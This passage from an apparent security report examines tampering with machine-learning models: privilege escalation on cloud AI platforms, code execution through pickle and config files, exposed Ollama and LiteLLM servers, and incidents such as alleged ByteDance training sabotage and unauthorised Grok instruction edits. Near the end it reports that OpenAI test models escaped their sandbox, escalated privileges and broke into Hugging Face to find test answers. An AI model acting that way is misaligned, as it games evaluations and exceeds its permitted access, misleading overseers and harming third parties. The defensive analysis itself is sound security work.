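| Agent Engine, Unit 42 | Ability to deploy an agent | All storage; some of Google's private images | Read | No | New documentation and deployment process; advice to use own account |
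| Dialogflow CX | Permission to edit one chatbot | Code that all the project's Code Blocks use | Both | Yes, decision logic | Fixed |
| Azure pipeline script | Write access to workspace storage | The machine's identity, up to subscription Owner | Both | No, but the code of a preprocessing step | Intended, but jobs now run snapshots |
| Azure storage keys | Reader role | Workspace storage, including notebooks | Both | No | Fixed |
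| SageMaker malicious model | A user imports the attacker's model | All storage in the account | Both | No, but another service's scripts | Default role narrowed |
| SageMaker notebook | Permission to edit and restart a notebook | The notebook's role | Depends on the role | No | No reply when Grzelak published |

None of these tests changed a model's weights. An attacker needs only read access to steal a model, and Unit 42 did copy the models in its test project. For tampering, most of the tests show only that an attacker could have written to the right place. The attacker would still have to find the right file, make a useful change to it, and get the platform to load it. The laboratory experiments on weights and templates suggest that someone with a copy of the model could make a useful change, and an intruder who can write to all of a project's storage can usually read it too.

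### The dispute over broad defaults

The vendors argue, reasonably, that anyone allowed to change a program's code can make it do anything the program has permission to do, and that no patch will alter this as long as customers run their own code. On this view, a company that lets an employee edit an agent has also let the employee use the agent's account. If the company doesn't want that, it should give the agent an account with fewer permissions or let fewer people edit it. Grzelak, who works for a security company, comes close to agreeing. He doubts that his own finding is a vulnerability and calls it "an unfortunate side effect of the design choices of the platform".

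But that argument doesn't fit well with how the platforms handle permissions. Google and AWS each require a separate permission to choose a program's account (`actAs` on Google, `PassRole` on AWS), which makes sense only if running code and using an account are different things. If changing the code amounts to using the account, the platform should require that permission for every change, but AWS checks it only when someone assigns the role. In ModeLeak's first attack, the attacker needed only permission to create a job, because Google supplied the account.

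Whether a case counts as elevation depends on what the owner intended, which is especially hard to establish here because Google created the service agents and set their permissions. Better documentation helps owners who read it make an informed choice, but it doesn't limit an attacker who has stolen an employee's password.

The Ray finding is the hardest to defend as intended behaviour. A company that gives someone a role called "Viewer" surely doesn't mean to give them root on a cluster and write access to its data, and Microsoft fixed a comparable problem with its Reader role. The Agent Engine findings are less clear-cut. Permission to update an agent includes permission to run code, so the objection is that the account can reach every bucket in the project, whether or not the agent needs it to. It seems fair to call that a bad default, whether or not it counts as a "vulnerability". Microsoft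 and AWS both changed the behaviour they had defended, which supports that judgement.

### Google's defaults in late 2026

Google has added safer options for agents but has kept the old default. Agents on Agent Runtime (formerly Agent Engine) still use the Reasoning Engine Service Agent account unless the customer chooses another, according to Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*. Agents in a project share this account. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) announce no change to the account's permissions between mid-August and 23 November.

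A customer can instead supply a service account for an agent, a training job or a deployed model. This makes $P_s$ in the formula smaller. Malicious code can still take the account's token, but the token gives it less access. Google Cloud suggests using such accounts to limit each user's jobs to one table or bucket. Each project can have at most 20 custom accounts per region and service, so a large company may have to let some teams share an account or split its teams among several projects. To use an account from another project, the customer must also let Google's service agent issue tokens for it.

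The newer option is to give each agent its own identity. With the settings in Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, an agent can access its own chat sessions and memories and basic services such as logging and models by default, but it gets no general right to read the project's storage. In November 2025, Google Cloud's *Use agent identity with Vertex AI Agent Engine* recommended these identities only for test environments. Google has since dropped that restriction.

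Google also ties each agent's token to the environment where the agent runs, so a thief who copies the token to another computer gets an error. That would have stopped Unit 42 from using the credentials it stole outside the agent. It presumably wouldn't stop malicious code from using the token inside the agent, so the narrower permissions are the more important protection. Developers have to ask for an agent identity when they create the agent. Otherwise the agent runs under the shared service agent or an account supplied by the customer.

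## Flaws and exposure in open-source machine-learning software

Cloud platforms and private servers run many of the same open-source programs to load, serve and connect models. A flaw in one of these programs can let an attacker's code in a model file run when somebody loads the file. A misconfigured server can also be open to anyone who finds its address.

### Why loading a model can run code

Most machine-learning programs are in Python, which has a built-in format called pickle for saving objects to a file. A pickle file holds a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, which the loading program carries out. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that some of these instructions import a Python function by name and call it. A legitimate file might use them to turn stored bytes back into an array of weights, but a file can name almost any function on the computer,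 including one that runs operating-system commands.

A pickle file can contain instructions that run with the permissions of the program that loads it. If a bank keeps its fraud model in a pickle file, someone whose only access is the right to write to that file can make the serving program do anything its account allows, including copying the weights from memory, changing scores and sending the account's token to an outsider. Checking the object after it loads doesn't prevent this, because the code has already run.

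Researchers have warned about this since at least 2011, but pickle is still common. Kellas and colleagues found that, in March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle model. They counted 2.1 billion downloads a month for these repositories, a figure that *PickleFuzzer* (2026) repeats. This total overstates the danger, because about 1.7 billion of the downloads were from repositories that also offered a safer format, and the count doesn't show which file people loaded. Repositories with only pickle models still had more than 400 million downloads a month. *DITTO* (2026) confirmed about 9,500 pickle-based models in popular, recently created repositories.

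### A model swapped during upload

Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a flaw in the Python SDK that customers' programs use to communicate with Vertex AI, Google's machine-learning platform. An attacker with no rights in the victim's project could exploit it using only their own Google Cloud project and the victim's project ID, which is often public.

The kit copies a model to a storage bucket, and the platform reads it from there. If the user didn't choose a bucket, the kit built the name from the project ID and the region. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so an attacker who worked out the name could claim it by creating the bucket first. The kit checked that the bucket existed but not who owned it, so it uploaded the victim's model to the attacker's project.

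The attacker then had about 2.5 seconds before Google's service agent read the file. In the researchers' test, an automated function replaced the model with a malicious pickle file in about 1.4 seconds. When the victim deployed the model, the serving program loaded the file, and its code sent the researchers the program's service account token.

With that token, they could read models from other deployments in the same Google-managed project, including one with its trained weights. They could also list the tables in the victim's data warehouse. ModeLeak's second attack had also reached other teams' models through a serving account. Google fixed that flaw, but the account could evidently still read more than a single deployment needs.

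Unlike most of the cloud tests described earlier, this one replaced a model. The researchers swapped in a file for stealing credentials and didn't try a working model with altered weights. They could presumably have swapped in such a model the same way, and that attack would have worked without pickle.

Unit 42 reported the flaw on 5 March 2026, after confirming it in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0. In version 1.144.0, on 31 March, Google added a random string to the bucket name, which only made the name hard to guess. It addressed the cause in version 1.148.0, on 15 April, by adding an ownership check. Neither fix makes it safer to load pickle files from other sources.

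### Number-only formats and restricted loading

The simplest remedy is a file format that contains no code for the loading program to execute. Hugging Face released one, Safetensors, in September 2022. It stores only the model's weights, and independent auditors have reviewed it.

Avoiding files labelled "pickle" is not enough, because other formats use pickle internally. The Vertex AI attack used a joblib file, and joblib is a wrapper around pickle. PyTorch's ordinary save function also produces pickle. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) also lists ONNX and HDF5 among the formats that can carry injected code. Kellas and colleagues are less worried about ONNX. They say that attackers could abuse some of its operations in certain settings, but that nobody has observed a real attack.

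For models already in pickle, the alternative is restricted loading. PyTorch, the main library for building models, has a "weights-only" loader that calls only functions on a short approved list and has been the default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories with only pickle models and found that 219 (15.4%) had a model this loader would reject. Some library developers respond by turning the restriction off for their users, as the developers of flair, a text-processing library, did.

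Restricted loading can also fail. In April 2025, PyTorch disclosed a flaw that let a crafted file run code even with the weights-only setting on. Programmers who write their own restricted loaders often get them wrong, too. *PickleFuzzer* cites research that found insecure custom loaders in 25% of the projects studied.

PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, works out a separate approved list for each library from its source code. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their tests and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. That is better than the fixed list, but users may well switch the protection off if one in five harmless models won't load.

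Hugging Face also checks uploaded files against a list of functions known to be dangerous. The scan misses dangerous functions that aren't on the list, and Kellas and colleagues made two malicious models that got past leading scanners. Hugging Face's scanner also flagged a harmless flair model as suspicious, and Kellas and colleagues had to read the flair library's source code to confirm the model was safe.

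Even a perfect format that stores just numbers protects only against embedded code. Someone who can write to a Safetensors file can still halve $w$, and the format would not block the handcrafted backdoors described earlier, because they consist entirely of ordinary weights. It also does not protect the other files that come with a model.

### A configuration file that ran code

Hugging Face's Transformers library downloads and combines a model's weights, tokenizer and configuration file. Some publishers include their own Python code with a model. The library should run this code only if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`, a setting that is off by default.

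Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes how a configuration file could bypass that setting. The library copied every entry in the file into its own settings, including internal ones that publishers were not meant to control. One of these selected the code for attention, a step in a language model's calculations. Since March 2025, the library had been able to download such code from Hugging Face. An attacker could set this entry to the name of their own repository, and the library would download and run whatever Python code was there.

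The attacker started with a free account for publishing models and gained all the permissions of anyone who loaded the attacker's model. The researchers' demonstration read passwords and keys from the user's machine and didn't change a model. Storing the weights in Safetensors would not have prevented the attack, because the code got in through the configuration file.

Version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026, fixed the flaw. The library now ignores two dangerous internal entries, and it runs attention code from outside Hugging Face's official collection only if the user has turned on `trust_remote_code`. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted entries, because a list of forbidden ones covers only the dangers someone has anticipated.

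The number of people at risk is hard to estimate. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an official record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable. But Pluto Security traced the dangerous code to version 4.56.0, from August 2025, and counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions before the fix. The attack also needed an optional package, `kernels`, which had only about 1.7 million downloads in that time, less than 1% as many. Downloads are a poor measure of installations, but most users were probably not exposed. However, Pluto Security says the package is common on GPU machines, which tend to hold the most valuable credentials.

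The public advisory appeared on 24 May, 81 days after the fix. Until then, the only public notice was a brief mention among routine repairs in the release notes. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

Another flaw in the library became public in June. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) reports that version 5.2.0, when loading a model type called LightGlue, read `trust_remote_code` from the downloaded configuration file and used it in place of the user's choice. The model's publisher could therefore give permission on the user's behalf. Given such flaws, it seems wise to treat loading any stranger's model as running a stranger's program, whatever the settings.

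### Servers and gateways without a proper login

An attacker doesn't need a malicious file if a server accepts commands from anyone. In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) argue that this exposure is predictable because developers design serving software for a trusted network and leave it to the operator to provide one.

Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware, has no login of its own. By default, it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but an operator who wants to share it changes one setting, which can open it to the whole internet.

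Anyone who can reach an open Ollama server can query its models, download new models to it, upload its models to an outside registry, and create, copy or delete models (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026, *OllamaDrama*). An outsider could steal a company's fine-tuned weights by uploading them to such a registry. An outsider can also supply a new template or system prompt when creating a model, and so could change the decision logic without changing the weights. Ollama gives every visitor the same rights, so an outsider gains no extra privileges within the program, but the access is still elevation of privilege if the owner meant the server to be private.

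LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes a company's requests to outside providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Every prompt and answer goes through it, and it can hold the company's access keys for all of these providers, so one gateway can expose more than one model. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), a study for the cloud-security company Wiz, examined 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that 9.6%, or about 295, accepted the default administrator key or required no login.

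The study also found that anyone with the default key could take full control of the host through LiteLLM's "guardrails" feature. Administrators use it to add custom Python code that checks prompts and answers, and the server ran this code as root. An attacker could also steal the host's cloud credentials through a feature that forwards requests to any address an administrator chooses. LiteLLM has fixed the guardrail flaw. It doesn't regard the forwarding feature as a vulnerability and hasn't changed it, so an attacker can still use it to steal credentials if a gateway accepts the default key.

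Shriki found a separate flaw in the part of LiteLLM that connects models to outside tools. If the gateway didn't recognise a token, it treated it as possibly belonging to another service and opened a session, so any made-up token worked. Hundreds of public gateways had this flaw, and attackers have since exploited it.

A gateway with a strong login may still not separate its users properly. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports that researchers at Check Point found a missing permission check in LiteLLM, which let anyone with an account change the gateway's configuration and potentially run code on it. This is a plain case of elevation of privilege, from ordinary user to administrator. LiteLLM fixed the flaw in version 1.83.9.

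An intruder on a gateway can read the traffic, steal the keys and presumably rewrite prompts and answers, but can't reach the provider's model weights.

### What internet scans count

In September 2026, Mysterium VPN announced that it had found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of them behind an HTTP login (Paganini, 2026, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*). The company sells a privacy service, so it benefits from alarming numbers. Some of the other endpoints may also be protected in other ways, since a program can show its own login page or refuse commands that arrive without a key.

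*Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an April 2025 scan that found 320,102 public services running 15 kinds of AI software. Only seven of the 37,242 copies of Open WebUI, a chat interface, answered the researchers' requests without a login, compared with 22,831 of the 155,423 Ollama servers, or about 15%.

That 15% replaced a much higher figure. In an earlier version of the study, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, reported that 80% of Ollama servers answered, based on a sample of 384. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about five percentage points,

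$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{384}}\approx0.05,$$

so chance can't explain the difference. Both versions count 309 answering servers in the sample, but out of 384 in the first and 877 in the second. The published version also discards 175 of the 309 answers as "template responses", generic replies with no real content. That leaves 15.3%, close to the result for the full set.

Only about 0.2% of the Ollama servers, or roughly 300, responded to requests to create or delete a model, which are the requests most relevant to tampering. Hou and colleagues suggest that some operators have partly locked down their servers. The figure may also be too low, because Ollama has no login for any of these functions, and a request can fail because it names a model that the server doesn't have. The number of servers where an outsider could have replaced a model was probably somewhere between 300 and 23,000.

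The length of a scan also affects the count. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days, but 36% appeared only once, and about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports a snapshot of 12,269 servers that required no login. These figures are compatible because a long scan includes machines that were never online at the same time.

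| Scan | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mysterium VPN, reported by Paganini | AI endpoints of all kinds | 36,769, with 2% behind an HTTP login |
| Hou and colleagues | Ollama servers found in April 2025 | 155,423, of which 22,831 answered without a login |
| SentinelLABS | Ollama hosts seen at least once in 293 days | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | Ollama servers with no login, February 2026 | 12,269 |
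| Shriki | LiteLLM gateways | 3,074, of which 9.6% had a default key or no login |

All these scans show that a server was reachable, and some also record its software version or whether it required a login. They don't show that an outsider could write to its weights, because proving that would mean changing a stranger's model, which would be unethical and probably illegal. They also don't show whether anyone has already tampered with the model, since the server would look the same from outside.

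Some of the servers are decoys. Hammouchi and Lenzini built decoys that imitate Ollama, LiteLLM and other programs, with believable version numbers and lists of models. They return prepared answers without running a model. A scanner that checks only version numbers and model lists would count them as exposed servers, and nobody knows how many decoys the published totals include. Some of the template responses that Hou and colleagues discarded may have come from decoys.

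Elzer and colleagues ran four decoy Ollama servers for 84 days in the summer of 2026 and recorded 290,887 requests. About 79% only asked for information about the server or its models. Another 3,983 tried to add, upload or delete models, and nearly all of those were downloads requested from 45 addresses. In 29 cases, a visitor tried to create a model under the name of an official one, perhaps to test the server's permissions or to trick its users into running an altered model. These attempts show an interest in tampering, but the decoys had no real models to alter, so the study doesn't show whether tampering has worked on a real server.

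## Reported incidents

Most public reports of real intrusions into machine-learning systems describe stolen credentials or intruders mining cryptocurrency on the systems' computers. The few that describe someone changing a model, or the rules around it, involve insiders.

### The ByteDance intern

In August 2024, ByteDance dismissed Tian Keyu, an intern in its commercial technology team. In a notice of 5 November, the company alleged that he had written and altered code in June and July to attack a research project's training jobs because he was angry about how the team shared its resources (iFeng, *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业*, 2026). ByteDance then sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus expenses and a public apology, and a Beijing court accepted the case on 25 November (Xu, *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training*, 2024).

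Posts already circulating on Chinese social media gave a more dramatic account, in which a trainee altered parameters on a group of GPU machines and caused up to $10 million in damage (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*). ByteDance said that claims of 8,000 GPUs and losses in the tens of millions of dollars were "seriously exaggerated", and that its online business, commercial projects and large models were unaffected. The allegation of altered parameters came from the posts, while the company's notice mentions only altered code, disrupted training and wasted resources.

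Tian's account has changed. Company insiders told iFeng that he first blamed another intern and complained to the police about false rumours. In an October 2026 podcast, he admitted interfering with a colleague's work. Yang (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*, quotes him as saying he had GPT write a program to stop or stall another intern's jobs and used it about five times in ten days. He said that the other intern had been stopping people's jobs and that the team's leaders had done nothing about it. He rejects the word "poisoning" but accepts that he should pay the damages.

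A court has since ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, a sixteenth of what ByteDance sought, and to forfeit all his wages, according to iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), which cites a copy of the ruling seen by Bloomberg. ByteDance's appeal was still undecided in mid-October, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). The ruling doesn't establish that Tian altered a model, because an intern can breach a contract by stopping a colleague's training job.

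If Tian's account is right, the incident was denial of service. Stopping a training job wastes computing time but does not change the last saved weights.

Five former colleagues give a different account in a statement they posted online under their own names within a day of the podcast. They say the sabotage lasted from March to July 2024 and began with feature extraction for LlamaGen, a research project on generating images from text. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) explains that the LlamaGen team used an existing language model to turn captions into numerical features, which it kept on a server the group shared. According to Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), the colleagues allege that Tian added noise to the language model's weights.

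An image model trained on such features would learn from captions that no longer matched their pictures, so its weights would be wrong even though nobody had edited them directly. Restoring the encoder wouldn't repair the features already on the server, so the team would have to extract them again.

From April, the colleagues say, Tian turned to Goku, a video-generation project, and changed the code that adjusts the weights. Normally, this code moves each weight $w$ a little way against the gradient $g$, which points towards larger errors:

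$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\eta g,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The colleagues allege that he reversed the direction of these steps, and also that he secretly doubled their size while the logs went on showing normal values.

An invented example shows what either change could do. Suppose the best value of $w$ is 3 and the gradient is $w-3$, so that

$$w_{\text{new}}-3=(1-\eta)(w-3).$$

With $\eta=1.2$, each step reduces the distance between $w$ and 3 to a fifth of what it was. If the program uses 2.4 without the engineers' knowledge, $w$ crosses to the other side of 3 at each step and the distance grows by 40%. Reversing the direction of the original step more than doubles the distance each time. The engineers would see the errors rise, but bad data or a badly chosen learning rate could also cause that, and the log would still show 1.2.

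Engineers often look for the cause by rerunning the job with the data in the same order. The colleagues say Tian made this impossible by tying the order to the current time, so it differed in every run. They also describe a change that very rarely made a machine skip a data exchange with the others, which froze the whole job.

It is hard to say how much of this account is true. The statement lists files that the colleagues say came from Tian's personal directory. iFeng found that the public profiles of some of the witnesses matched the jobs they claimed, which supports their identities but not their allegations. Huxiu describes the account as one-sided, and Tian had not responded to its details by mid-October. Someone independent would have to examine the original files and the records of who ran them to verify the allegations.

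If the whole group could write to the shared server, Tian would not have needed elevated privileges to corrupt the features there. The colleagues also allege that he left a backdoor on a shared drive that let him send commands remotely. If those commands ran under other people's accounts, that would be a much clearer case of elevation of privilege.

### A conviction in Beijing

A Beijing court sentenced an engineer to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system, in what the Chinese press calls the city's first criminal case over sabotage of an AI model. Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports that the engineer, surnamed Wang, worked for a company with a department that made short dramas with AI. He must also pay the company about 204,000 yuan.

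His criminal conviction is better evidence of sabotage than anything public about ByteDance. The conviction alone doesn't show that he altered weights, though, because the offence in Chinese law also covers deleting data and interfering with how a system runs.

### Grok's instructions

The clearest public cases of changed decision logic involve Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. In February 2025, users found that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, and the company reversed it.

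Three months later, early on 14 May, someone again edited the instructions for Grok's replies on X, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that the edit was unauthorised, that it required Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review of such changes. xAI did not name the person in its statement.

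xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and to set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. The second promise is the most revealing. It implies that at least one person could technically change the live instructions alone, and that the review was a rule the system did not enforce. By the test of what the owner granted, that person had the right to propose a change and gained the use of a right to deploy it, so this looks like elevation of privilege as well as tampering. The February case is less certain, since xAI didn't say whether the employee had bypassed a required review or only failed to consult anyone.

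Publishing the instructions helps outsiders only if Grok receives the same text. The monitoring team can catch a bad change no matter who approved it. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies for about 16 hours. xAI blamed an update to code that ran before the language model, not the model itself, and didn't call the update unauthorised. Users could not have told from the answers alone which of these changes were authorised.

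None of the three required new weights.

### Stolen credentials from MLflow

MLflow is an open-source program that many companies use to track experiments and keep a model registry. Attackers needed no account to exploit a flaw in its server, and they began doing so in August 2026, within hours of the flaw receiving an official number, according to WatchTowr, a security company cited in SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*.

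The flaw was in a feature that sends notifications about the registry to an outside address. By default, anyone who could reach the server could have it test an address and see the reply. MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026) explains that the server checked the address it was given but not the addresses it was redirected to. An attacker could therefore use the server as a confused deputy to get credentials from the metadata service of the cloud machine it ran on.

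SecurityWeek reports that attackers stole credentials and secrets, but mentions no change to any model. The affected server was for model registries. Such servers often have write access to the storage that holds the models, so some of the stolen credentials may well have been enough to replace a model. Version 3.15.0 fixed the flaw, but installing it doesn't revoke credentials that an attacker already has.

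### Three intrusions that Microsoft investigated

The same month, Microsoft (2026) described intrusions into three kinds of AI software. The first was a LiteLLM gateway. Microsoft believes the attackers got in without a password by combining two flaws, one that let a logged-in user run commands and one that weakened the login check.

The attackers took the keys for outside model providers and the gateway's database password from the gateway's process. They used the password to copy the database's records of models and customer keys. They also installed a program to mine cryptocurrency, removed other miners' scheduled jobs, and added their own login key so they could return. Like any such gateway, this one gave no access to the providers' model weights.

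The second target was RAGFlow, which lets language models answer questions using a company's documents. Here the attackers did rewrite part of the application, adding code that loaded whenever RAGFlow started and copied each new provider key a user entered, along with the name of the model it was for. Microsoft could not tell which flaw the attackers had used to get in.

In this case, the attackers could write to the program that connects users to a model. They could presumably have changed the instructions it sent or the answers it returned. Microsoft reports that they used this access to collect keys, and it saw no mining.

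In the third case, attackers got past the login of Kestra, which runs automated workflows, and submitted a workflow. They searched the settings of other containers on the machine, which often include passwords, and mined cryptocurrency. A company could use the same kind of software to run a training pipeline, where this access would give attackers far more than computing power. Microsoft does not report that any of the three intrusions altered a model.

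Other attacks on LiteLLM follow the same pattern. Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026) reports that the security company Darktrace caught one in June when a gateway kept contacting known cryptomining servers. In April, attackers exploited another LiteLLM flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure, according to SC Media. It quotes a researcher at the security company Sysdig as saying that the average in 2025 was 23 days. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Wiz ran decoy AI servers for 90 days and recorded stolen credentials, cryptomining and attempts to slip instructions to models. Such instructions can change what a model does in one conversation, but not its stored weights.

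### Ray clusters

Ray, a library for spreading machine-learning work over many computers, has been a target for longer. Its job interface traditionally accepted jobs from anyone who could reach it. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, disputed that this was a vulnerability because it expected operators to run Ray only on trusted networks, but many operators put it on the open internet.

In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported a campaign it named ShadowRay, which had been running since September 2023. The attackers submitted jobs to exposed clusters, collected passwords and access keys, and mined cryptocurrency on the GPUs. In November 2025, Oligo reported a second campaign, in which hijacked clusters searched for others and spread the attack to them.

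These attackers were almost ideally placed to tamper with models, because a job on a Ray cluster can often read the training data and write the finished model. Oligo warned in 2024 that intruders could corrupt models this way, but the attacks it documented mainly involved theft and cryptocurrency mining.

### A model that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. The test measured how well the models could attack computers, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards for it. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted in NewKerala's *OpenAI, Hugging Face Boost Security After AI Exploit* (2026), the models used a previously unknown flaw to get internet access, gained further privileges inside OpenAI's research network, and then found a way into Hugging Face's production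 database.

OpenAI said the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and went to extreme lengths to achieve a narrow goal. OpenAI and Hugging Face noticed the activity independently, and Hugging Face contained it on its own systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident showed the need to work together on safety and give defenders wider access to AI tools.

OpenAI uses the term "privilege escalation" for part of what happened. The models gained access to read the test answers, and neither company's statement about the incident mentions a change to a stored model. The stolen answers could still have misled OpenAI by making the models look better at the test than they were.

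### Why there are so few reports of tampering

| Incident | Starting access | What they reached | Read or write | Model or decision logic changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Tian's account | Intern | Another intern's training jobs | Could stop jobs | No |
| ByteDance, colleagues' account | Intern | Text encoder and training code | Both | Yes, but unproven |
| Grok, February and May 2025 | Employee in February; unnamed person in May | Live instructions | Write | Yes, decision logic |
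| MLflow | No account | Cloud credentials | Read; more with the credentials | None reported |
| LiteLLM | Probably no account | Provider keys, database, host machine | Both | None reported |
| RAGFlow | Unclear | Application files and new provider keys | Both | Application code, but no model reported |
| Kestra | No account | Workflows and other containers' settings | Both | None reported |
| Ray | No account | Jobs on the cluster | Both | None reported |
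| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Models in a test environment | Test answers in a database | Read | None reported |

Suppose $N$ cases of tampering happen in a year, victims notice a share $d$ of them, and a share $p$ of those become public. The number of public reports is then

$$R=N\cdot d\cdot p.$$

One report could represent a single case, or 100 cases if victims notice one in ten and disclose one in ten of those.

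Tampering is probably rare among strangers who scan the internet for open servers. Cryptocurrency mining pays on almost any machine, and stolen keys are easy to use or sell. Changing a stranger's model pays only if the attacker knows what the model decides and has a way to profit from it. The RAGFlow attackers had a good opportunity to tamper with answers but took keys instead. Insiders, by contrast, know what a model is for and may have a grudge or a reason to want a particular answer.

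Tampering is harder to notice than mining. A miner uses a lot of processing power and contacts addresses that security companies already know. The Grok edits came to light because the public could see the instructions or the strange answers. A false scale in the bank's fraud model would leave ordinary payments unaffected, and a thief whose payment went through would have no reason to report it. In Huxiu's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), the former ByteDance colleagues say their team took turns for months trying to trace faults made to look accidental. If that is true, even specialists who knew something was wrong took a long time to suspect a person.

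There is also some sign that companies are reluctant to disclose these incidents. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024 but didn't confirm it publicly until October, after rumours had spread. Many countries require companies to report stolen personal data, but changing a threshold or weight may not expose any personal data, in which case those rules may not apply.

To estimate how often tampering happens, auditors could compare deployed models with trusted copies at a random sample of companies, and publish the result even if they found nothing. If they checked 300 models chosen at random and found none altered, the true share would probably be below 1%, since at a share of 1% the chance of finding none is

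$$0.99^{300}\approx0.05.$$

That check would miss sabotage of the kind alleged at ByteDance, where the training job itself produces the bad weights, so the "trusted" copy is already wrong. To detect it, auditors would have to retrain some models from data and code they trusted, and allow for the small differences that arise between untampered runs.

Companies could measure how often they detect changes to their models by planting harmless ones in their own test systems without warning the staff who monitor them. If the staff found only two out of 20, a year without an alarm would be weak evidence that no one had altered a model. Comparing public reports with the confidential files of insurers, regulators and the firms that companies hire after a break-in would help show how many incidents are detected but not disclosed. If those files held dozens of altered models, nondisclosure would be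 the main reason for the small number of public reports.

The fake Ollama servers that Elzer and colleagues ran had no real model to alter. A decoy with a working model and writable weights would show whether intruders change the weights when they can.

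## Access-control designs for machine-learning infrastructure

In many of the attacks on cloud platforms, an intruder took over one program whose account had access to far more than the program needed. To avoid this, the bank with the fraud model has to decide what each person and program may read or write, and make its platform enforce those decisions.

### A permission matrix for the fraud-score system

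A permission matrix is a table of granted access, with a row for each identity and a column for each asset. The bank's matrix has six identities. The data engineer maintains the payment records. The feature job computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from those records and prepares features for training, and the training job learns $w$ and $b$. The release service puts approved files into the registry. The serving process loads the files from the registry and scores payments. To keep the example small, it also applies the threshold. The auditor checks the work of the other five.

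| Identity | Raw data | Preprocessing parameters | Weights | Threshold | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | Write | None | None | None | Add |
| Feature job | Read | Write drafts | None | None | Add |
| Training job | None | None | Write drafts | None | Add |
| Release service | None | Write | Write | Write | Add |
| Serving process | None | Read | Read | Read | Add |
| Auditor | None | Read | Read | Read | Read |

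"Write" includes reading. "Drafts" are new versions in a separate store that the serving process can't read. "Add" means adding entries but not reading, changing or deleting any. The three levels that Tidjon and Khomh use (none, read and write) are too coarse for the logs, because a job with write access could delete the record of its own actions. In this design the serving process can only read its model file, whereas one of their examples gives a prediction service full access to its own.

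Only the release service can write to the live weights, but others can influence them through the data that the programs pass to each other. The data engineer can write to only one column, but the feature job turns those payment records into preprocessing parameters and features, the training job turns the features into weights, and the release service publishes the result. The payment records affect every part of the model except the threshold.

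### Two takeovers

Suppose a malformed cheque image in the payment records gives an attacker control of the feature job. Even with separate accounts, the attacker can copy the payment records. This is a serious loss, but the matrix can't prevent it because the job needs those records. The attacker can't change the live model directly, but can put a false $\sigma$ of 800 in the draft parameters. That value must then wait for the next release and pass any checks the bank makes first. If the release service publishes it with the existing weights, the bank will start accepting payments between 633 and 2,233 euros.

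If the attacker takes over the serving process instead, they can copy the preprocessing parameters, weights and threshold, watch incoming payments, and return any score they like. No permission matrix prevents a hijacked serving process from returning false scores. But the stored model is unchanged, so the false scores stop when the bank shuts down the process and starts a clean copy.

Now suppose all four programs share one account. For each asset $a$, the account needs the highest level that any program $E$ needs:

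$$G_{\text{shared}}(a)=\max_E\,G_S(a,E).$$

| Program taken over | Separate accounts | One account for four programs |
|---|---|---|
| Feature job | Read payment records; write features and draft preprocessing parameters | Read payment records; write features, all drafts, and the live preprocessing parameters, weights and threshold |
| Serving process | Read the live preprocessing parameters, weights and threshold | The same as for the feature job |

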